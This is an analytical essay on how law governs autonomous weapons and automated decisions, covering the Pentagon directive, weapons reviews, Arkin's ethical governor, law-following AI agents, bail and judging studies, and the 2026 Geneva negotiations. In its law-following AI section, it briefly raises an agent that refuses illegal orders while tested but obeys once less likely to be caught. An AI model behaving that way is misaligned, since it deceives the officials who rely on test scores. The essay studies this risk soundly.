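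Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the June memorandum contained more continuity than change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, was more concerned, and asked the defence secretary how he would manage the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would write the requirement of human judgement into statute, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress on such rules in committee. The episode gives supporters of binding law a strong example, because an administration can replace even a good directive in three months if it finds it inconvenient.

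### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control of it.

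Suppose twenty missiles are approaching a warship. The crew cannot consider each interception, but the captain can check that no airliner is nearby and then switch on the automatic defences. If the same ship has an hour to prepare an attack on a building ashore, the captain can reasonably be expected to do much more. If the law required an operator to approve every shot, the ship could be sunk in the first case, and a careless click would satisfy the rule in the second. The flexible standard produces sensible results in both cases if people apply it honestly.

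The weak point is the Pentagon directive's requirement of "appropriate" human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) observes that the phrase has no agreed definition. Proportionality is vague too, but international judges have applied it to real attacks by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. Under the directive, the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate, and does not have to defend its answer in court. American allies have chosen similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British policy of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

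The standard also misses some of the most important software. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that just compiles a commander's target list may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the decision to strike is increasingly made in software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, and that the Pentagon should count such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without a person. The paper makes this proposal while also urging the United States to develop autonomous weapons faster.

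### Weapons reviews under Article 36

States that consider existing law sufficient often point to its requirement that they review new weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The reviewers are usually military lawyers, advised by engineers and sometimes doctors. They start with a description of the weapon, its intended use and its test results. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They may approve it, reject it, ask for changes or restrict its use. If a weapon can recognise warships but not civilians, they might approve it for use on the open sea but not in a harbour.

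Each state reviews its own weapons, and none has to publish the result. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only about twenty are publicly known to conduct reviews regularly. The United States, India and Israel have not joined, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 makes legal review compulsory, but of the four governments discussed here, only Russia has accepted Article 36 as a treaty obligation. A modest reform would be to persuade more states to carry out the reviews and publish how they do it. A government that believes existing law is enough should find this hard to oppose.

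Software creates a different problem for the reviews. A rifle stays the same after it passes, but within six months a drone may have had a dozen updates or learned from its own missions. A small change to a target-recognition program's training data can alter its behaviour in ways that nobody notices until it encounters an unfamiliar vehicle. Lawyers then have to decide when an updated weapon counts as a new one.

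The directive requires retesting changed software and repeating the senior review when the changes are substantial. This is more than many states are known to do. Before a weapon enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is a safety feature, but it also makes the original review go out of date. An army at war that changes its software every week to defeat enemy jamming will be under pressure to call most of the changes minor.

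### Control before launch

Some defenders of existing law argue that a person can exercise all the necessary judgement before launching a weapon, by limiting its targets, area and time and setting the conditions under which it must stop. On this view, a weapon that stays within those limits is carrying out the user's will, much as an artillery shell carries out the gunner's, and neither person has handed a moral decision to the weapon. The directive relies on similar reasoning when it requires a weapon to keep to the time and area its commander intended.

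The argument works well for some weapons. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. An officer who sends one over a stretch of desert for an hour knows fairly well what it will hit, and can consider in advance whether destroying any radar there would be lawful. A second decision at the moment of impact might add little.

This argument works less well when the target is described more loosely and the flight is longer. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be responsible for what followed. Suppose one tank has parked beside a clinic. The commander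 wanted that tank destroyed, but had weighed only the harm of hitting it in open country.

Existing law already deals with changed circumstances. Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A gunner cannot recall a shell, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, before much can change. If a drone searches for six hours without a radio link, its user has given up the chance to notice a clinic and call off the attack. So control before launch counts as human judgement only while the facts the user considered are likely to remain true. Defenders of flexible standards can accept this and set shorter time limits, but they would need to agree on how short, and the word "appropriate" does not specify a limit.

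### Schmitt, Anderson and Waxman against a ban

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, replied in 2013 to Human Rights Watch's first call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He distinguished a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could aim it at a military target anywhere. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself, because a navy could use it against warships far from any civilian. A commander who sent it into a crowded town would break existing law, and Schmitt saw no reason to excuse the commander because no human pulled the trigger.

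He seems right that existing law forbids the attack on the town, but punishing the commander is harder. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who sincerely trusted the manufacturer's tests may not have known that, however careless the trust was. A treaty could close this gap without banning the weapon by making it a crime for commanders to deploy a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

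In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman gave more practical reasons for opposing a ban. They expected software to take over in small steps, first tracking targets, then choosing which to engage first, then firing, so a ban would have no obvious place to draw the line. They also doubted that the states most likely to misuse the weapons would obey a ban. They wanted the United States and its allies to develop standards for their own forces, explain them publicly and let them become shared norms. Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration largely follow that plan.

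Supporters of a treaty can cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. Humanitarian law already prohibited needless suffering in 1995, but the CCW's parties still adopted a protocol that specifically bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The specific ban meant that states did not have to argue about how much suffering is needless. The precedent has limits, though, because a blinding laser is easier to define than an autonomous weapon, and few armed forces depended on blinding lasers.

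The shared norms that Anderson and Waxman hoped for have developed unevenly. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Russia has not endorsed the American declaration, and it could also refuse to join a treaty. A treaty could still add a clear obligation for the states that did join, including any that now rely on "appropriate" judgement.

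### Firms under the law they already have

The same argument applies to civilian uses of AI, since a firm that discriminates, deceives customers or dismisses staff unlawfully is liable whichever tool it used. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a test that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless the test is related to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. That principle applies to software as well as to the paper tests in that case. American lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so citing a computer's decision is not an adequate explanation.

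Regulators have applied such laws to automated decisions without waiting for a statute on AI. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software had automatically rejected older job applicants. Such laws have an advantage over rules written for AI because a firm cannot escape them by replacing an algorithm with a spreadsheet, and legislators don't have to amend them each time the technology changes.

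But these laws depend on someone discovering the breach and acting on it. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to sue, so even a lawyer who thinks discrimination law is adequate might want a new duty to tell her. Enforcement can also weaken without a change in the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, which is how biased software often does harm.

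Even full enforcement would not help the ride-hailing driver whose account was closed automatically by software. If the software treats drivers of every race and age equally badly, the platform may not have discriminated against anyone. If the law classes the driver as self-employed, as it does in many places, the rules on unfair dismissal don't apply either. A platform can comply with most of the older laws without anyone looking at the driver's case.

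## The case that machines could apply the rules better than people

Campaigners for a treaty and the governments that resist one both expect people to apply the law. Some engineers and lawyers think machines could eventually apply it better. Like Huq, they care most about reducing mistakes, which here means wrongful deaths and unjust refusals. Their argument requires only that software do less wrong than the people who decide now, so it can hold even if Pope Leo is right that a machine cannot be a moral agent.

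### Fear, anger and inconsistency

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that unmanned weapons could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, lists the motives Arkin's machines would lack: self-preservation, fear, anger, revenge and misplaced loyalty. A soldier who thinks a figure in a doorway may be armed has to shoot or risk being shot. A robot can wait to find out, because if the figure shoots first, the army loses only a robot.

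Anger seems to affect how soldiers treat civilians. When US Army researchers surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. A former US naval weapons operator who is now a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told an assembly of Nobel laureates in 2026 that service members are "sometimes tired, scared, angry".

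In courts, the complaint is that judges are inconsistent. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* reports work by Ash and Chen on 26 American appellate judges who later joined the Supreme Court. Judges whose earlier opinions cited the most Republican-leaning precedents were 32 percentage points more likely to vote conservative on the Supreme Court than those who cited the most Democratic-leaning ones. Some of that gap may reflect honest disagreement about what the law is, but the outcome for a litigant still depends on who hears the case.

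*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about a hypothetical defendant, and some also saw an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. For affluent defendants, the estimate lowered the probability of a jail sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent. For relatively poor ones, it raised the probability from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. This disparity is hard to excuse, but whether people blame the judges or the court's decision to buy the score will depend on how much they trust software.

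### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype based on this argument and called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines at a safe speed. It is one of four designs in Arkin's 2009 book, according to a synopsis in Just Security. The governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon. It runs only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for the mission, and it works in four steps.

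1. The sensors assign the target to a class, such as combatant, with a degree of certainty. If that falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor blocks the strike.
2. The governor checks the strike against a list of prohibitions, each written as a logical statement. One of them is true if the weapon has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. A single true prohibition blocks the strike.
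3. It then looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, the weapon holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. Last comes proportionality. The program takes the most effective weapon available, tries different release positions, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from the rest. If even the least harmful position does too much damage for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the strike.

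A small table sets the most civilian harm allowed for each target. Military necessity is rated from 1 to 5, and civilian harm from none to high. A target rated 1 justifies no civilian harm, a target rated 2 justifies a low level, and a target rated 5 justifies any level. Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration.

The group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one run, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

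One advantage of the design is that people can inspect it. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin contrasted this kind of logic, which can produce an explanation of its reasoning, with deep learning, which may give good results without one. Two people must also approve any change to the laws of war in the governor's memory. This offers some protection against a general who wants to remove the ban on attacking hospitals, but little if both people serve under that general.

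In the simulation, the hospital was already labelled for the governor. In real use, sensors would have to identify it, and Arkin's group acknowledged that the design assumes they can. Pfaff gives an example of how hard this may be. Soldiers hunting an insurgent burst into a room, and several children with knives run towards them. In a Sikh village, the soldiers might know that the knives are religious symbols and see that the children are playing. A program with a perfect rule against shooting civilians would still shoot if it classified the children as attackers.

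### A proportionality check in numbers

Suppose a governor of this kind evaluates a strike on a lorry carrying a mortar, parked beside a block of flats. The governor can select a large bomb, which is almost certain to destroy the lorry, or a small missile, which is less reliable. The figures in this example are invented.

| Input | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the lorry carries a mortar | 93% | Estimated from sensors |
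| Certainty required before attacking | 90% | Chosen before the mission |
| People in the flats | 12 | Estimated from surveillance |
| Chance that the large bomb kills each of them | 25% | Estimated from weapon tests |
| Chance that the small missile kills each of them | 5% | Estimated from weapon tests |
| Chance that the small missile seriously injures each of them | 10% | Estimated from weapon tests |
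| Expected civilian deaths acceptable for a mortar | 1 | Chosen before the mission |
| Weight of a serious injury, compared with a death | 0 | Chosen before the mission |

The lorry passes the identification test. The large bomb would kill an expected 3 civilians (12 × 0.25), which is over the limit, so the governor rejects it. The small missile would kill an expected 0.6 (12 × 0.05), so the governor allows it.

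Suppose the scene stays the same but an official raises the limit from one death to four. The large bomb is then allowed, and because the program tries the most effective weapon first, the expected death toll rises from 0.6 to 3. If the official instead leaves the limit at one but counts a serious injury as half a death, the small missile scores 0.6 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.2, and the governor blocks the attack altogether.

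The count of residents could also be wrong. If 24 people were at home, the small missile would be expected to kill 1.2 of them, and the governor should have blocked it. Investigators could discover that mistake afterwards and improve the surveillance, but they could not determine whether the right limit was one or four.

A defender of the governor can reply that commanders make the same choices without writing them down, and may make them differently after a bad night. Lawyers can examine a written limit and argue about it before anyone dies, which is a real advantage if the army discloses the limit. But a single limit for all mortars will still be wrong for some, such as a mortar that has run out of ammunition.

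The CSET researcher finds software that simply answers yes or no on proportionality at machine speed "highly problematic", but welcomes software that helps a soldier find the relevant evidence faster. The army could then let the soldier spend the time saved thinking about that evidence.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Arkin's programmers had to translate the law into logic by hand, but language models can read it as lawmakers wrote it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) bases a proposal for AI agents on that ability. By agents it means systems that carry out tasks on a computer as well as a human expert would. An agent could be perfectly loyal to its user and still break the law whenever this helped the user and nobody was likely to notice. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen". Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on agents,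 without giving them rights, and would require developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts.

Before carrying out an instruction, a law-following agent would look up the laws that might apply, consider whether the action would break them, consult a human lawyer in hard cases, and refuse if the action was illegal. If a minister told it to search journalists' tax files for something embarrassing, it would refuse, as a conscientious official might. The proposal therefore addresses the worry that a government with obedient machines no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about using it in government, partly for this reason and partly because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They would let agencies deploy an agent only if it first reached a minimum score on a test.

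O'Keefe and colleagues do not think an AI agent must obey every law. Laws against murder and laws protecting constitutional rights matter more than laws against jaywalking, so they would start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. An agent that prepared target lists would also need to read the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, and the rules of engagement for the operation. A bank's lending agent would need the law on credit and discrimination, though O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far to impose the requirement on private firms.

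When the law is unclear, an agent that trusted its own interpretation might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, provided the agent ignores the chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But they note that many rules binding a government never reach a court. Proportionality is almost such a rule, since tribunals have ruled on very few attacks. An agent could confidently refuse to bomb a refugee camp, but it would have few rulings to help it decide whether to strike the lorry beside the flats.

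Developers would also have to make choices that legal systems now leave to many people. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and warn that perfect compliance could give rarely enforced rules a force that legislators never intended. Conversely, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI (2026)* points out that actions that are harmless when people take them may be harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, a million agents checking a website for bargains every second could shut it down without breaking a law written for human shoppers.

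Compliance is even less certain to last. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)* finds the legal side of the proposal workable, but argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting compliance. An agent might refuse every illegal order in a test and obey one later, when it was less likely to be caught. Officials who relied on the test score would then have less protection than they thought.

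### What the bail study measured

The best-known evidence that software can outperform officials is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of more than half a million defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. The researchers trained a model to use a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to estimate the risk of a missed court date. In their simulation, releasing the lowest-risk defendants first cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates.

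The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether the defendants who were jailed would have come back to court. A bank likewise never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Kleinberg's team used the fact that some judges released many more defendants than others, although cases reached them more or less at random. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the model choose which of them to jail until the share jailed matched a strict judge's. The model still did better than the strict judges. This test is sound for defendants whom lenient judges release, but the larger headline figures also depend on assumptions about people whom the judges jailed.

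A judge may also know things that the file leaves out, such as whether the defendant's family came to the hearing, or may care about more than missed court dates. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan to the same New York data to separate real mistakes from decisions that such knowledge or priorities could explain. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The errors are therefore real, but the data prove them for a smaller share of judges than the 2018 figures might suggest.

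The algorithms' advantage also depends on the task. An earlier experiment had found that untrained people predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people did not get immediate feedback on each prediction, and judges seldom get such feedback.

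A model may accurately predict the wrong thing. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department digest from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, explains that the model predicted missed court dates because these were the only legal ground for deciding release in New York City's non-felony cases. New York's legislators had therefore made the moral choice. Where the law leaves the aim open, the model's designer makes that choice. If only missed court dates count, a judge who jails a man because he has threatened his wife will look mistaken. A lender that trains its software to predict profit may end up preferring customers who pay late and owe fees.

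In war, even the basic records are missing, so nobody has anything like the New York data to show that a weapon picks targets better than a commander does. An army may never learn that a man it killed was a shopkeeper. Pfaff describes how missing records misled software in Iraq that recommended safe roads for convoys based on past attacks. Convoys had stopped using one road because it was so dangerous. The software therefore had no recent attacks on record there and rated it among the safer roads. A convoy took the road on the software's recommendation, and American soldiers died in an attack.

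### Language models as judges

Language models can go beyond the narrow predictions of bail software to decide a whole case and write an opinion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. The defendant was a general convicted of aiding atrocities. In some versions he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the tribunal. The experimenters also varied whether an earlier ruling supported upholding the conviction or overturning it.

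GPT-4o decided the case 100 times. Like the students, it mostly followed the precedent and ignored the general's character. The judges were swayed mostly by his character and largely ignored the precedent. When the precedent supported conviction but the general was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it about 40 per cent of the time. The judges' figures are rough because only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case. Whether they were wrong is also debatable, since the precedent was persuasive rather than binding.

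Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then used a more ordinary dispute about a car accident. A badly injured passenger was due $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half the versions, a rule required a Wyoming court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, a South Dakota court had to follow a standard and choose whichever state had the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both parties lived.

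GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test gave it 52 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always followed the standard instead of the rule. It was perfectly consistent, but it made a plain legal error in every Wyoming case.

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, because the South Dakota standard arguably allows other answers. That explains much of the gap but not all of it. Averaged across the versions of the case, the judges gave the expected answer about 45 per cent of the time under the South Dakota standard and 77 per cent under the Wyoming rule. So even if every South Dakota decision was defensible, the judges broke a clear rule in almost a quarter of the Wyoming cases, though they had only 50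 minutes and no clerks to help.

Many of the departures from the law favoured the injured woman. The judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of decisions, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. Perhaps they thought it unjust to leave her with a third of what she had lost. If so, they were exercising moral judgement, which was scored as error. The driver, who would have to pay roughly half of the full award himself, could fairly answer that he was entitled to have the law applied as it stood. The experiment is good evidence that the best models can apply a legal text reliably, as a law-following agent would need to, but it does not show whether they would recognise a case in which applying the text is wrong.

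In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on everyday dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, on average, than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". This suggests that software can offer something sensible on moral questions. But readers were rating how good the advice seemed, and the person who asked for it still had to decide whether to take it.

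### Who answers for the remaining mistakes

Suppose better software cuts an army's wrongful killings from ten a year to four. That is a good reason to buy the software, but in Sparrow's view the army would still owe an explanation to the families of the four people it killed.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan addressed this problem by designing a "responsibility advisor" to work alongside the governor. It deals with responsibility before the mission and, according to Communications of the ACM, includes an override like a big red button. Someone would then be on record as responsible, but, as with Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", that person would never have considered the victim.

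Pfaff replies that armies already often fail to punish anyone for wrongful deaths, and he doubts that having nobody to punish is morally different. He also sees why it might be harder to fix, because a government can remove obstacles to a prosecution, but it is less clear what it should do when there is nobody to prosecute. He would spread responsibility among a system's designers, the officials who buy it and its commanders. He would allow a weapon to operate with no possibility of human intervention only where commanders can trust it to do at least as well as soldiers. Spreading responsibility may make all these people more careful, but it may also let each of them blame the others.

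The governor can only block or modify a strike that something else has proposed, so a compromise is possible. An army could have a commander consider and approve each attack, then have the software block any that break a prohibition. The families would have someone to ask, and the software would stop some of the commander's angry or careless decisions. But the army would lose the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, and commanders might approve attacks more freely if they expected the software to catch their mistakes. The army would also have to decide who could override the software, since wrongly blocking a strike might get its own soldiers killed.

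## What rules on autonomous weapons would require, and whether they are too vague

Arkin's governor could block a strike only because people had already decided which strikes it should block. Governments that want to keep autonomous weapons under human control have to make similar decisions in law, including what a commander must know before launching such a weapon and what she must still be able to do afterwards.

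### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It has also asked states to limit what all other autonomous weapons may attack, for how long, over what area and on what scale. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

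The ban on unpredictable weapons builds on existing law, since a commander who cannot tell what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at military objectives. A drone that keeps learning from its own missions might fall under the ban even if it has made few mistakes so far. The ban's scope depends largely on what "sufficiently" means, because nobody can predict exactly where even an artillery shell will land.

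The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed precise wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the stored description that a weapon compares with what its sensors detect. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who climbs a border fence would be illegal. A weapon that targets tanks would stay legal even though it kills the crew, because its profile describes a vehicle.

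The ICRC's main reason is that a soldier is protected from attack the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon may fail to detect this. Better sensors could weaken that argument, but not the ICRC's other reasons, which concern who might use the weapons. Armed groups could acquire or modify them, and police forces could use them against civilians, even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

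Among the limits, the ICRC puts most weight on restricting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status quickly. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that learned to attack the bus while it carried troops may still strike it once the passengers are back on board.

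The proposal's ban on targeting people is precise enough that an inspector could enforce it by reading the target profile. The limits on time and area leave more to judgement, because the ICRC gives no maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

### The wording adopted in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report by consensus, so the text had to be acceptable to Russia, Israel and the United States as well as to Austria and Pakistan. The report's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is close to the working draft's and covers any system "capable of" attacking by itself with fatal results.

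According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the adoption that this definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which distinguishes a particular formation from a class of target, much as the Pentagon's directive does.

EJIL: Talk! argues that the definition may be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon, but the adopted text covers components "operating together" with it. In a modern network, a different radar or computer may supply the target each time, so a state might have to treat all of them as parts of a weapon and review their legality.

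The report's central requirement is "control and human judgment". The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report a week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said this requirement serves to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise control and judgement, and lists measures for doing so.

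The phrase had changed several times. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it was one of the two themes that received most attention in 2025. That December's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that in this draft the chair also moved the phrase from the part restating existing law to the part with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By the summer the phrase no longer included "context-appropriate", and in the last week the delegates argued over the order of the remaining words.

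The order mattered because "human judgment and control" implies that the control is human too. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records Pakistan's warning that unqualified "control" could suggest a machine controlling itself. Israel wanted the new order because the old one might imply that somebody had to supervise the weapon throughout its flight. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Norway called even the original wording a major concession, but would accept the reversal if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

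A more serious dispute concerned the chair's suggestion that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will be lawful. Israel asked him to remove this condition and require only that the use comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected that the condition was too weak, because a commander could make the determination in good faith, launch the weapon and have fulfilled her duty, even if she could then do little to restrain it.

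Norway, building on an Irish proposal, wanted people to be able to act on their judgements while the system operates, including when circumstances change. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Norway answered that somebody must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one, and that this did not mean constant control. This seems a good answer for a drone that searches for hours, but it leaves open whether the law requires any new judgement in the few seconds available in missile defence.

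The delegates also disagreed about whether the list of measures was compulsory. The ICRC insisted that every measure applies to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, and pointed out that the list contained no numerical thresholds that could constrain an army. Israel regarded the measures as possible tools and wanted to add the words "where appropriate". Canada also did not regard them as obligations that must all be met.

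The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the adopted report with the chair's June draft and found that several safeguards had been removed entirely. One was a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires, a milder version of the ICRC's first ban. Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable assessment based on the available information. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria replied that it had long been in the draft without objection and merely restated existing duties.

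The June draft had also required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons work. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions. Traceability, for instance, meant recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them. The group dropped the terms instead of defining them. The chair says the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but this duty is vaguer than the one the group dropped.

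The ICRC's most checkable rules were also left out. The July draft did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. A limit on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself was removed at the final session. Norway had valued this limit because a weapon that reached it would need fresh authorisation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. If the report is vague, that is partly because governments rejected the precise rules.

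### "Meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It started from two cases it expected most people to reject. In the first, a machine uses force with no human control at all. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude the second, in which a person presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is happening.

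The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. In a 2016 article, the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that it was popular partly because it was imprecise. Governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it required. She proposed treating existing humanitarian law as a minimum, so that nobody could interpret the phrase in a way that reduced the protection civilians already have. That would not settle how much human involvement the phrase adds to existing law, if any.

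The events of September 2026 support Crootof's diagnosis. Turkey, Russia and Austria all joined the consensus on the report's wording, but they took different positions on human control. Shortly before the report's adoption, Turkey put on record that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law. Russia said a week later that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and wanted a treaty to define which ones are acceptable.

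A critic can argue that a vague treaty on autonomous weapons would be worse than none. A careful army would restrict itself to avoid breaking an uncertain rule, while a careless one would announce that its weapons were under human control and change nothing. The careful army would be at a military disadvantage, and civilians facing the careless one would gain no protection. Voters in both countries might also believe that the problem had been solved.

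Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepts part of this criticism, since it says the content of the concept matters more than the name. The governments disagree most about that content.

### One munition under three definitions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it detects something that matches its target profile, then dives into the target and explodes. Suppose a brigade launches one to spend two hours searching 100 square kilometres of farmland for tanks. The area contains a village. Officers found no civilians near the tanks in that morning's video, but enemy jamming will prevent anyone from contacting the munition after launch.

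Three positions from the Geneva debate can serve as definitions of adequate control:

- Under Israel's wording, people may exercise control indirectly, provided the use complies with humanitarian law.
- Under Norway's wording, people must also be able to act on their judgements during the operation if circumstances require a new assessment.
- Under the ICRC's position, people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of the particular attack, and the weapon may attack only military objectives by nature.

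The table compares the brigade's mission with an easier mission and one that raises a different problem. The verdicts assume officers have checked the area properly before each launch.

| Mission | Israel | Norway | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars in an empty desert, 30 minutes, no radio link | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Tanks in farmland with a village, 2 hours, no radio link | Allowed | Not allowed | Unclear |
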